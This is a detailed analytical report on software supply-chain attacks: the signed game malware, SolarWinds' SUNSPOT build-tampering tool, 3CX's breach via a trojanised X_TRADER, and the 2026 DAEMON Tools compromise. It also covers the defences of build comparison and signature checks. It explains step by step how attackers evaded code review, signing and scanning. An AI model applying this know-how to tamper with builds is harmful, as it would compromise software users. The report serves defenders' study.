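While looking for similar malware, Kaspersky found it in validly signed programs from three other Asian companies. Electronics Extreme and Innovative Extremist, both from Thailand, had signed infected versions of the zombie survival game *Infestation*, and Zepetto, from South Korea, had signed infected files of the shooting game *PointBlank*. (Kaspersky says the three companies were based in three different countries, but the ones it names come from two.) By April 2019 the certificate authority had revoked Innovative Extremist's certificate. Zepetto's was still valid, though the company seemed to have stopped using it at the end of February.

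The infected games dated from the end of 2018. The malware had been compiled into them rather than patched in afterward, and it usually sat ahead of the game's own code. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers either had access to the source code or inserted the malware at the game companies during compilation.

It found a tool that would do the latter. Someone had uploaded an altered copy of Microsoft's linker to a public malware-scanning service in late 2018, along with signed infected programs from the same campaign. A linker is the part of the build environment that joins compiled code to standard libraries to make a finished program. The altered linker loaded a malicious module, which replaced one of these libraries with the attackers' version only when the program being linked had the name they were looking for. The developers' other programs were not infected. Kaspersky couldn't tell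 whether a developer had installed the altered linker unknowingly or the attackers had planted it after breaking in.

Kaspersky attributes all of these attacks to the group behind ShadowPad, the toolkit that Avast found on Piriform's build server. The malware in the games computed certain digests in much the same way as the ASUS malware, and the researchers found a newer version of ShadowPad on the network of a company that the attackers had breached. Costin Raiu, who then led Kaspersky's research team, thought the attackers might have first entered ASUS through CCleaner, since ASUS was on the CCleaner target list, but he offered this as one of several hypotheses. Malwarebytes says that later investigations attributed the ASUS attack to Chinese state-sponsored hackers.

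If the malware got into the games through the altered linker, the archive comparison that would have exposed the ASUS malware would not have caught it. The infected game would have been the only build, so the company's records would have contained the same file that customers received. Kaspersky recommended that software vendors check each program for injected malware even after signing it.

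## The SolarWinds Orion builds of 2020

Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes IT management software, released signed updates to its Orion platform that contained a backdoor investigators call SUNBURST. Many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used Orion to manage their internal networks. The attackers inserted the backdoor with SUNSPOT, a tool on SolarWinds' build server that replaced one source file just before the compiler read it, then restored the original.

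Investigators at SolarWinds recovered the tool used to tamper with the build, so they could show step by step how code that no SolarWinds developer had written ended up in a program that SolarWinds signed. In the CCleaner case, Cisco's researchers had to infer the tampering from a valid signature and a build path.

### From first access to disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Attackers gain access to SolarWinds' systems |
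| October 2019 | SolarWinds ships an Orion release containing the attackers' harmless test code |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers compile SUNSPOT and begin inserting SUNBURST |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases signed updates containing SUNBURST |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |
| 13 December 2020 | The security company FireEye publishes its findings |

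In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* started its timeline in September 2019, with the earliest suspicious activity the company had found so far. Krebs on Security (2021) gives the exact day as 4 September. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the attackers had had access to the company's development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before the October 2019 test. That puts them inside by about January 2019, more than a year before the first build with a backdoor.

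SolarWinds never established how the attackers got in. The likely routes it named were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a deception such as a phishing email. Once inside, the attackers copied files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products, though it could not determine their contents.

The October 2019 release appears to have contained changes designed to test whether the attackers could get code into Orion's builds. The test succeeded, and SolarWinds sent the release to customers. For more than a year, nobody at the company reported anything wrong with it. The test code did no damage, but SolarWinds had not approved it. If the company had rebuilt that release on a clean machine and compared the two programs, it might have had about four months' warning before the real attack.

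In June 2020 the attackers removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' systems, which made it less likely to be found there. They lost little by doing this, because customers who had installed the updates still had the backdoor. SolarWinds investigated and fixed other vulnerabilities in Orion during this period but did not identify SUNBURST.

### How SUNSPOT worked

The most detailed account is CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis that the security company published in January 2021 while helping SolarWinds with its investigation. SolarWinds compiled Orion with a Microsoft build tool that comes with Visual Studio. The attackers set SUNSPOT to start whenever the build server started, under a name resembling that of a genuine Windows component. It then did the following:

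1. Once a second, it looked through the programs running on the server for Microsoft's build tool.
2. When it found the tool, it read from the computer's memory the instructions the tool had received, which showed what the tool was compiling. If the project was not Orion, SUNSPOT left it alone.
3. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT computed the digest of one source file and compared it with the digest of the version the attackers expected. It also checked the digest of its own backdoored replacement, which it carried in encrypted form.
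4. If both digests matched, it saved a copy of the original file and put the backdoored version in its place, under the same name.
5. The compiler read the backdoored file as part of the normal build.
6. When the build tool finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the spare copy.

Most of the attackers' precautions were meant to keep the build from failing, since a failed build would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause. The digest check in step 3, for example, detected whether a developer had edited the file since the attackers prepared their version. If so, the replacement might no longer have worked with the rest of Orion, so SUNSPOT recorded an error in its own encrypted log and let the clean build go ahead.

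The operators could also switch SUNSPOT off by leaving a signal on the server. It would finish any replacement already under way before stopping. Killing it halfway through a replacement could have left Orion's source code partly altered.

Compilers print warnings about questionable code to the build logs. The attackers surrounded their additions with standard instructions that turn off these warnings for that part of the file. CrowdStrike notes that this helped the investigators a little, because the instructions were a clue to which parts the attackers had edited.

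The finished backdoor was inside an Orion plugin. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes it as an altered version of a digitally signed SolarWinds component that stayed dormant at first and then contacted outside servers. A genuine Orion function started the backdoor in the background, and if it failed to start, Orion ignored the error and kept running. According to SolarWinds, the attackers ran the operation from servers in the United States and made its traffic resemble legitimate network traffic.

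SUNSPOT used a digest check to confirm that the source file on the build server was the version the attackers expected before the compiler read it. SolarWinds had no similar check against its approved source code. Such a check would have detected the tampering only if it ran during compilation. Even then, it would not have been very reliable if it ran on the build server, since attackers with that much control could have interfered with it.

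### The gap between reviewed source and built program

SolarWinds concluded that the attackers had not modified its source code repository and had done all their tampering in the automated build environment. A reviewer who read the repository before or after the build would have seen clean code. The source file that the compiler used on the build server would also have looked clean after the build, because SUNSPOT had restored the original. The malicious source code was in a readable file only while the build was running.

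People outside SolarWinds had the released program but not the repository. In December 2020, before SUNSPOT became public, the security company ReversingLabs concluded that the attackers had directly modified the affected plugin's source code, and had probably compromised both the build system and the signing system by October 2019 (The Hacker News, 2020).

ReversingLabs was right that the compiler had read modified source code, but nobody could tell from the released program whether that code had come from the repository or had existed only during a build. Because SUNSPOT inserted the code just before compilation, SolarWinds signed the result itself, and the attackers did not need to break into the signing system.

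The signing step worked correctly on a bad input, so keeping the key in a hardware security module would have made no difference. Requiring two people to approve each signature would probably not have helped either, because both would have seen approved source code and a build that finished without errors.

The signing system could not have verified the program by comparing its digest with the digest of the source code in the repository, because source code and compiled programs are different files with different digests even when nobody has tampered with them. The only direct way to check that the program came from the approved source code is to compile that code again, on a machine the attackers don't control, and compare the results.

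More thorough review of the source code would not have caught the backdoor, because the reviewed code was clean. Reviewers would have had to examine the built program, either by analyzing its compiled code or by running it on a networked machine until the backdoor's dormant period ended and it contacted the attackers' server. If an AI developer converts or compresses a checkpoint after testing it, the conversion tool runs at the same stage as SolarWinds' compiler did, after the review and before the signature.

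### 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 victims

SolarWinds estimated from its own download records that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version. People often mistake this figure for the number of organisations that the attackers hacked. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became chief executive in January 2021, called it "our best estimate of who may have downloaded the code" in an interview for WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*.

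SolarWinds then narrowed the figure down. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. SolarWinds did not say how many customers were in either group, so there is no firm count of installations. In a sample of DNS data (records of computers looking up internet names), it found that only a very small proportion of the online servers had any activity with the attackers' server. From this it estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

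SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number and was extrapolating from a sample, but the counts from Washington are close to its estimate. TechTarget quotes an early official statement that described the campaign as intelligence gathering and said that "fewer than ten U.S. government agencies" had so far been identified among the victims. By the time of a Senate hearing in February 2021, the usual figures were nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which both CyberScoop and The Washington Times (2021) report.

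Nine agencies and 100 companies add up to slightly more than SolarWinds' figure of "fewer than 100". The figures are rounded and may not measure quite the same thing, since SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through SUNBURST. On either count, the attackers broke into well under 1% of the customers who may have downloaded the update.

The attackers used the backdoor to install a second stage, called TEARDROP, on the networks they wanted to explore further. By January 2021, investigators had found TEARDROP at organizations including the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments and the Administrative Office of the US Courts, according to Krebs on Security. As with CCleaner, every customer with an affected version had to search its own network to find out whether the attackers had gone further.

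### Two support cases and an unfamiliar phone

When SolarWinds reviewed its past customer inquiries, it found two support cases from before the attack was identified that it believed might be related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause of the suspicious activity. The second came in November 2020, and SolarWinds did not find the backdoor then either. In January 2021 it was still investigating whether either case was connected to the attack.

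Two security companies that worked on the first case also missed the backdoor. If SolarWinds' staff looked for an explanation in Orion's source code, a natural place to start, they would have found nothing, because the code was clean. Rebuilding Orion and comparing the result with the customer's copy would have been a much better test, but SolarWinds doesn't say whether anyone did this.

FireEye found the attack because the attackers had also broken into FireEye. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said at an Aspen Institute event covered in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* that the first sign was someone getting into the company's network the way its employees did, but with a second phone newly registered to an employee's account. That was suspicious enough for FireEye to declare a full-blown incident. Mandia told senators that the attackers had by then been in its network for "several months",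 according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

In early December 2020 FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools it uses to test its customers' security. Its investigation led to the SolarWinds software. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (FireEye, 2020), published on 13 December, revealed the altered Orion updates and named the malware in them SUNBURST.

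The discovery started with an odd login at one victim, about nine months after the first affected release, rather than with an inspection of Orion. At the February hearing Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, complained that neither the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity operation nor anyone else had detected the attack before FireEye announced it. It is hard to say how long the attack would have lasted without that discovery, because the attackers had already removed their code from SolarWinds and had spent months in the network of a company that investigates intrusions.

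The United States and other governments attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*. FireEye first tracked the attackers as a new group, then in May 2022 merged them with one it calls APT29. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, suspected Russia partly because of the type of breach, the attackers' care in collecting data and the specific keywords they searched for. SolarWinds said in January 2021 that it had not independently verified who was responsible.

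### Three builds instead of one

SolarWinds notified its customers, released corrected versions of Orion and paid for outside help with upgrades. The accounting firm KPMG closely inspected its build environments, while CrowdStrike searched the wider network. SolarWinds also reduced staff privileges, tightened login requirements and increased monitoring. By May 2021 it believed the attackers were gone. That month, a US executive order called for new security standards for software sold to the federal government, including separate build environments.

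The change most directly relevant to SUNSPOT is that SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, which use different build systems and user credentials, and compares the builds.

Suppose attackers planted SUNSPOT in one of the three build environments. That environment would produce an Orion plugin containing SUNBURST, and the other two would produce clean ones. SolarWinds would know from the mismatch that something was wrong, even though the repository looked fine and no build had failed. To get past the comparison, the attackers would have to make the same change in all three environments. They would need separate stolen credentials for each and, since the build systems differ, probably a separate version of the tool.

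SolarWinds doesn't say whether it makes the comparison before or after it signs the program. The comparison should come first. If SolarWinds signed the program and then found a mismatch, it could still hold back the release, but a malicious file with a valid signature would already exist, and an intruder on the network might be able to copy it. SolarWinds would then face the same choice about revocation that Piriform faced. The signing system should also sign exactly the file that passed the comparison. Otherwise an attacker could replace the file between the comparison and the signing.

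Comparing builds is also difficult in practice, because untampered builds from the same source code often differ slightly. The compiler may record the time of the build, or the folder where it was working, as it did in the malicious copy of CCleaner. Three untampered builds could therefore have three different digests. SolarWinds must either force its build systems to produce identical files or ignore certain differences when it compares them, and it doesn't explain which it does. Ignoring more differences gives an attacker more room to hide a change. Other ways of comparing a program with its source before signing have the same problem.

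If SolarWinds handled these details well, the comparison would very likely have caught both SUNBURST and the October 2019 test code. As long as the attackers had changed only one of the environments, it would also catch an altered linker like the one Kaspersky connected with the infected games, or an altered start-up file like the one Gorelik suspected at Piriform.

However, several kinds of attack would get through:

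- If someone put malicious code into the repository and won approval for it, all three environments would compile it and agree.
- The same is true of a malicious outside library that all three environments use, or a compiler that was already altered when SolarWinds installed it in each of them.
- An attacker who can get a file signed without sending it through the build would avoid the comparison altogether. The ASUS attackers apparently worked this way.

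SolarWinds also listed its other checks, which include automated code analysis, a scan for open-source components and penetration testing by its own staff. Code analysis helps catch ordinary mistakes and malicious changes in the repository. If SolarWinds ran it on the repository's copy of the code, it would have been no better than a human reviewer at detecting SUNSPOT's changes.

### The SEC's case, 2023 to 2025

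On 30 October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy G. Brown, in a federal court in New York. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it was the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer, and the first civil fraud case it had litigated over a public company's statements about cybersecurity. The court had to decide whether SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about the company's security, so the adequacy of the build process mattered only as far as it bore on that question.

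The SEC filed an amended complaint in February 2024. On 18 July 2024, ruling on the defendants' motion to dismiss, the court let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over a security statement on SolarWinds' website and dismissed most of the other claims.

A year later, on 2 July 2025, the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle and needed time for the paperwork and for the SEC's commissioners to consider it, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). Instead, on 20 November 2025, the SEC and the defendants jointly filed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means the SEC cannot bring the same claims again.

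The terms are in the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025). Neither side pays the other's costs. SolarWinds and Brown gave up any right to recover their legal fees from the government, and any claims against the SEC and its staff over the case. (The stipulation misdates the original complaint by ten days, and in one place puts the court's 2024 ruling in 2025.)

The SEC gave almost no reasons for the dismissal. Its public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), states that the SEC was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods remarks that the stipulation doesn't address what may have changed.

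SolarWinds called the outcome a "vindication", according to SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*. That is understandable, since the company and Brown had defeated most of the claims in 2024 and the SEC then dropped the rest. But the fraud claims that survived the 2024 ruling never went to trial, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled its investors.

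## The 3CX desktop app of 2023

In March 2023, customers of 3CX, which makes phone and video-calling software for businesses, received signed desktop app updates that contained malware. As at SolarWinds, the attackers had reached the machines that built the software. SolarWinds never learned how its attackers first got in, but 3CX traced its breach to X_TRADER, another company's trading program that a 3CX employee had installed. Attackers had altered that program too, and it also carried its maker's valid signature.

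3CX hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, to investigate. Charles Carmakal, a senior executive there, told reporters that Mandiant had never before found concrete evidence of one software supply-chain attack leading to another, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*.

### A new signature on a retired program

Trading Technologies, a Chicago company, made X_TRADER for professional derivatives traders and retired it in April 2020. In November 2021, attackers signed an altered version with a Trading Technologies certificate and put it on the company's website. Nobody has publicly explained how they got the signature.

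In February 2022, Google's researchers found that North Korean hackers had planted code on the same website to attack its visitors. The researchers seem not to have noticed that the site was also offering the altered program. According to CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain attack*, Google published its finding in March, and the 3CX employee apparently downloaded X_TRADER in April, though Zero Day reported that Mandiant did not know the exact date. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) dates the start of the campaign to November 2022. That is too late to include this download, because Trading Technologies' records show no downloads of the altered program after 26 July 2022.

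The employee could have followed the usual advice exactly, since the installer came from the maker's website and had a valid signature in the maker's name. Checking the signature would not have revealed that the maker no longer produced the program. Trading Technologies was much better placed to notice the problem, because a retired product should not receive new signatures.

3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports that the employee had installed X_TRADER on a personal computer, and that the malware in it gave the attackers administrator-level access. Mandiant believes the attackers stole the employee's 3CX credentials from that computer. Two days after infecting it, they used the credentials to enter 3CX's network through its VPN. They then collected more credentials, moved from machine to machine, and eventually compromised the Windows and macOS build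 environments. According to Zero Day, 3CX used these build servers to sign its software as well as compile it, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key.

### Trading Technologies' objection

Trading Technologies disputed Mandiant's description of this as a supply-chain attack. Its spokesperson told Zero Day that the company had never supplied 3CX and had no relationship with it. X_TRADER was a niche product that required an account, and clients had received repeated notices during an 18-month wind-down. She said nobody had reason to download it, because the company had stopped hosting it after early 2020, and she did not know why a 3CX employee would have done so. Mandiant had told the company about the compromise on 11 April, nine days before publishing, and the company said it had not had time to verify the claims.

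The objection has some force. X_TRADER was not a component of 3CX's product, and 3CX had not bought it, so "supply chain" is an awkward name for the link between the two companies. But the dispute is mostly about the label. Mandiant's main claim was that attackers had altered a vendor's signed program and distributed it from the vendor's own website. The day after Mandiant published its findings, the vendor, Trading Technologies, confirmed that the altered software had been available on its website from November 2021 to August 2022. It later said that 97 people had downloaded it.

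Some of the other people who downloaded it may have been valuable targets. Symantec found the altered X_TRADER at two energy organisations, one in the United States and one in Europe, and at two organisations involved in financial trading. Symantec dated the infections to September through November 2022, after the last recorded download. Zero Day suggests these victims may have waited before installing the program.

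Trading Technologies said it would struggle to investigate because it had "literally turned off everything" that ran X_TRADER. That may be why it is still unclear whether the attackers used the company's signing system or stole its key.

Trading Technologies' certificate expired in October 2022, and six months later nobody had revoked it. Revoking it should have been easy, because the company said it had used the certificate for no other product, whereas Piriform and ASUS had also signed legitimate software with the certificates their attackers used. Revocation still mattered after the expiry date if the altered program had a timestamp, because a timestamped signature can remain valid after its certificate expires.

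### Two altered libraries in the Windows app

3CX built its desktop app with Electron, a free framework for making desktop programs out of web technology. The attackers changed two of the standard libraries that come with Electron: FFmpeg, which handles audio and video, and a graphics library that Microsoft makes and signs.

The attackers added code to FFmpeg and hid an encrypted payload in the graphics library. When a user opened the 3CX app, it loaded FFmpeg as usual. The added code then read the payload from the library's file, decrypted it and ran it. According to Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023), the payload found the addresses of the attackers' servers in icon files on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. It then downloaded a program that collected system information and browser history.

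ReversingLabs' *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update* (2023) showed that Windows still reported a valid Microsoft signature on the altered graphics library.

### Why Microsoft's signature still verified

An Authenticode signature is usually stored inside the file it signs. The digest can't cover the signature, because the signer has to compute the digest first. The digest therefore leaves out the area that holds the signature, along with a few fields that record things like its location and size. The attackers put their payload in the signature area, so Windows computed the same digest as before and the signature verified.

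Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) describes this gap and argues that the design leaves no executable code outside the signature. This is true in that Windows doesn't run anything stored in the signature area. The 3CX payload was inert data until a different program, the altered FFmpeg, extracted and ran it.

Microsoft learned of the weakness from a simpler case. The makers of some installers had stored a web address in the signature area so that they could sign an installer once and then produce many versions that downloaded different programs. Attackers replaced the address. The signatures remained valid, and the installers downloaded the attackers' program and ran it without checking it. Microsoft pointed out that if the developers had stored the address in the part of the file that the digest covers, changing it would have broken the signature.

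Microsoft's update of December 2013 added a stricter check that treats a file as unsigned if anything other than zeros follows the signature data. The check was optional at first, because some software makers needed to change how they built their programs, and Microsoft planned to make it the default on 10 June 2014. It later dropped that plan but let administrators turn the check on through a registry setting, according to a later version of its advisory reproduced in Rapid7's *CVE-2013-3900*. In 2023 gHacks' *Malware exploits decade old Windows bug, which has an opt-in fix* reported that upgrading to Windows 11 might remove the setting.

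The flaw, CVE-2013-3900, is on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Vulnerability analyst Will Dormann notes in SC Media's *3CX breach highlights Windows flaw with non-mandatory fix* that attackers were still using it ten years after Microsoft disclosed it.

With the stricter check on, Windows would have treated the graphics library as unsigned. ReversingLabs thinks security products are likely to allow a file with a genuine Microsoft signature, so this could have helped. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because ordinary Windows programs will load unsigned libraries, and the attackers could have stored the payload in FFmpeg or some other file in the package. Microsoft also acknowledged that a developer could place unverified data inside the signature data itself, which the stricter check doesn't cover.

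### The same payload under 3CX's signature

3CX signed the installer that contained both libraries. The installer's digest covered all the files inside it, including the part of the graphics library that Microsoft's digest left out. But the payload was already in the package when 3CX signed it, so the signature covered the payload too.

Microsoft could fix the first problem, incomplete coverage, by changing what Windows checks. Any release made up of many files, including model weights, can have the same problem. But 3CX's signature on the installer already covered every byte, so extending it would not have helped. Two of the malicious copies of FFmpeg also had valid 3CX signatures. ReversingLabs thinks 3CX's build process probably signed whatever components it had fetched, without anyone examining them.

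People initially disagreed about the source of the altered libraries. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, blamed an infected "upstream library". FFmpeg's developers replied that they publish only source code, not compiled libraries, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant*. ReversingLabs estimated that attackers had compromised the repository from which 3CX's build process fetched Electron's files, though it found no sign that other developers had received the same malicious code. Mandiant later found evidence of intruders on both build systems, which better explains the altered libraries. In its summary of Mandiant's findings, 3CX didn't specify at what point in the build the intruders swapped the libraries.

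3CX had a good chance of catching the change before release. ReversingLabs compared the last clean Windows version with the first malicious one and found that:

- Someone had modified the graphics library after Microsoft signed it, which doesn't happen by accident in a normal build.
- FFmpeg now referred to the graphics library.
- Most of the other libraries had the same compile time, to the second, on 30 November 2022. FFmpeg's was 12 November.

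ReversingLabs sells a product that makes such comparisons, and the clues were easier to recognise once people knew the app was malicious. Still, an unexplained change to a Microsoft library would have been worth investigating, and it was visible without the source code.

An even simpler check was to compare the digests of the two libraries with those in the official Electron release. SolarWinds had to build its own program three times to have something to compare, but 3CX had not written these libraries and had little reason to change them. 3CX would have had to run the comparison on a machine outside the build environment and before signing the libraries, since adding a signature changes a file's digest.

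### The Mac app that Apple notarized

The attackers also altered the Mac app, and did so earlier. Version 18.11.1213 was clean on Windows but malicious on the Mac, so customers could not tell from the version number alone whether their copy was safe.

*Smooth Operator* (2023), a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examines the Mac malware. 3CX had signed the infected package and Apple had notarized it. The malicious code was in the Mac version of FFmpeg, in a function that ran whenever the app loaded the library. Like many Mac programs, the library contained two sets of machine code, one for Intel processors and one for the ARM processors in newer Macs. The NCSC found malicious code only in the Intel set. The CCleaner attackers had similarly altered only that program's 32-bit edition, and in both cases the signature also covered the clean code.

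The malware was new, so Apple's scan missed it. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, analysed the app for his foundation, Objective-See (2023). When he looked up the altered library on VirusTotal, no antivirus engine had flagged it. The library was also just one file in a 381-megabyte app. Wardle wrote that when he saw Apple's approval, he briefly wondered whether the Mac version had been altered at all. He kept looking and found the malicious code, but a less determined analyst might have stopped there.

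The malware also waited between 7 and 20 days after its first run before contacting a server. Restarting the app did not reset the delay, because the malware saved the date to a file. Anyone who tested the app for a day would have seen no traffic to the attackers.

The server's reply could include a second stage, which the malware saved and ran without checking it. The second stage that the NCSC examined had no developer certificate or notarization. It collected the name and domain of the victim's 3CX account, sent them to the attackers and deleted itself from the disk. The NCSC thinks it was meant to help the attackers decide which victims to pursue.

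Apple then revoked the signing certificate, which also cancelled the notarization, according to Objective-See. Issuing revocation tickets for only the infected versions would have been narrower, but revoking the certificate probably did 3CX little harm, since Galea said the Mac version had only a couple of thousand users.

### A week of alerts

Security products detected the Windows app by its behaviour, as they had with CCleaner. The security company SentinelOne (2023) saw a spike in detections from 22 March, and its software automatically quarantined the installers. TechTarget reported that Sophos and ESET products also flagged the app.

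On 3CX's forum, customers asked about the alerts. Moderators seemed to treat them as a mistake by SentinelOne and told customers to contact SentinelOne. One customer suggested that 3CX do so itself and settle the question for everybody. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, a 3CX representative answered that there were too many antivirus companies to call them all.

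Galea said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products often flagged internet calling apps by mistake, so "we didn't take it that seriously". 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, saw that no engine flagged it, and did not investigate further. It had also scanned its code for malicious files before release and found nothing.

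A clean VirusTotal result was weak evidence that the app was safe. VirusTotal's engines mostly examine a file without running it on a real customer's machine, while the alerts had come from products monitoring the app as it ran. 3CX gave more weight to the test less likely to detect new malware. Several unrelated products flagging the same new release was a good reason to look again, even though false alarms were common and one was a reasonable first guess.

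On 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023) reported malicious activity coming from the signed 3CX app and, in a few cases, attackers working by hand on victims' machines. 3CX confirmed the problem the next morning. The malicious installers remained on its website until the evening of 29 March, a week after the first detections, according to Tenable's *3CX Desktop App for Windows and macOS Reportedly Compromised* (2023). In a notice later on 30 March, 3CX called it fortunate that antivirus companies had flagged and blocked the app.

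### Hundreds of thousands of downloads, fewer than ten known targets

Many researchers feared another SolarWinds because 3CX claimed more than 600,000 business customers and 12 million users. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the infected update, but Mandiant could not say how many had.

Far fewer victims mattered to the attackers. Kaspersky saw infected 3CX installations all over the world, most of all in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France. But it found Gopuram, a full backdoor that it believes was the attackers' main tool, on fewer than ten machines. That count covers only Kaspersky's customers, so the true total may be considerably higher. Kaspersky also saw that the attackers had a specific interest in cryptocurrency companies, and MITRE ATT&CK later listed defence organisations among the targets.

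Ben Read of Mandiant explained to reporters why attackers infect so many victims they have no use for. If 5% of victims have something worth stealing, an attacker who infects 20 gets one useful victim, and one who infects 100 gets five. (CyberScoop quotes him as saying 20 for the larger group, presumably a slip.) As of April 2023, Mandiant had seen no evidence that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency.

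Mandiant has high confidence that the group behind the attack is linked to North Korea. Kaspersky attributed the attack to the North Korean group Lazarus with medium to high confidence, partly because in 2020 it had seen Gopuram on the same machines as another Lazarus tool.

### The replacement app

3CX advised customers to uninstall the desktop app and use its web version instead. It released an interim build on 30 March but warned that it could give "no guarantee", since it had only 24 hours to make the changes. It promised a rebuilt app with a new certificate within a day or two.

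Changing the certificate gave customers a simple way to block the malicious versions. Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* pointed out that administrators could block everything signed with the old certificate, because 3CX would not use it again. That would also block older, clean versions, but customers had been told to uninstall those anyway.

Mandiant checked build 18.12.424 of the new Windows app and found no evidence of compromise, but 3CX released build 18.12.425 instead. According to 3CX, the certificate change required a new naming convention, so it reopened the build. The difference was probably trivial, but Mandiant's finding was about 18.12.424. Customers received a different file with a different digest, along with 3CX's assurance that only the naming had changed.

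## The DAEMON Tools and eScan compromises of 2026

Between 8 April and 5 May 2026, people who downloaded DAEMON Tools from its official website could receive a backdoor that carried the developer's valid signature. DAEMON Tools opens disk image files as if they were physical discs. Three months earlier, the update service of eScan, an Indian antivirus product, also delivered malware to customers, but researchers disagree about whether the signature on it was valid.

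According to *CPUID website hacked* (2026), Kaspersky investigated both attacks, as well as one on the text editor Notepad++ and one that redirected download links for the hardware monitor CPU-Z to malicious files. Kaspersky concluded that reports of supply-chain attacks were increasing. Four cases investigated by one company are weak evidence of a trend, but the DAEMON Tools attack closely resembles the older ones.

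### Eight infected installers in four weeks

Kaspersky (2026) found the infected installers, versions 12.5.0.2421 to 12.5.0.2434, in early May and traced them back to 8 April. Kaspersky told The Hacker News (2026) that the attackers had compromised only the Windows version, not the Mac one.

The attackers altered three programs in the installation: DTHelper.exe, DiscSoftBusServiceLite.exe and DTShellHlp.exe. All three had the signature of the developer, AVB Disc Soft. They run when the computer starts, so the backdoor became active even if the user never opened DAEMON Tools. It sent the computer's name to a server whose address imitated the real DAEMON Tools website's, and ran any commands the server sent back. The address was registered on 27 March, 12 days before the first infected release.

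The backdoor was in the programs' start-up code, as it was in CCleaner. Its location doesn't show how it got there, because the ASUS attackers changed similar library code in a program that ASUS had already compiled.

Kaspersky lists eight infected installers with different build numbers, and nine altered copies of DiscSoftBusServiceLite.exe alone. The attackers therefore got their code into successive releases for almost four weeks, and each release had a valid signature. This suggests that they had lasting access to the systems that produced the releases, not a single chance to swap a file.

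### What Disc Soft found in its build environment

The vendor's own investigation supports this account. Disc Soft's *Security Incident Affecting DAEMON Tools Lite* reports "unauthorized interference within our infrastructure" and places the tampering with the installation packages in the company's build environment. Disc Soft had not yet found the root cause and did not blame any particular group.

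The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-8398* (2026), is less specific, attributing the attack to a breach of the vendor's "build or distribution infrastructure". A breach of the distribution servers alone would not explain why the altered programs carried AVB Disc Soft's signature.

Disc Soft's statement doesn't mention the certificate or the signing key, so, as with ASUS, customers can't tell whether the attackers copied the key or only got files signed inside the vendor's network. They also can't tell from it whether Disc Soft has asked for the certificate to be revoked. Unless the certificate is revoked, an infected installer saved in April may still pass the signature check.

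Disc Soft says it received notice at about 07:00 GMT on 5 May and finished its response in less than 12 hours. It secured the affected systems, removed the infected files, audited its build and release process, and released version 12.6. But it rebuilt the product before it knew how the intruders had got in. Kaspersky noted the next day that the new release "no longer includes the malicious behavior". This is independent evidence about one file, but it doesn't show that the build environment was clean.

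Disc Soft says the attack affected only the free edition of DAEMON Tools Lite. This is plausible, since SUNSPOT targeted only Orion on SolarWinds' build server, but Disc Soft doesn't explain how it checked the paid edition or its other products. It also gives the affected version as 12.5.1, while Kaspersky lists only builds of 12.5.0. Anyone with a free copy from that period would be safer removing it than relying on the version number.

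### Thousands of infections and about a dozen targets

Kaspersky recorded several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries and territories. Most of the victims were in Russia, Brazil, Turkey, Spain, Germany, France, Italy and China, and about 10% of the affected systems belonged to businesses and other organisations. Kaspersky sees only machines that run its products, so the real total is probably higher and the mix of countries may differ.

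On most of these machines, the attackers tried to install only a program that collected information, including the computer's name, language settings, running processes and installed software. They sent a small second-stage backdoor, which could download files and run commands, to only about a dozen machines. These belonged to government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations in Russia, Belarus and Thailand. Kaspersky concluded with high confidence that the attackers used the collected information to choose these machines.

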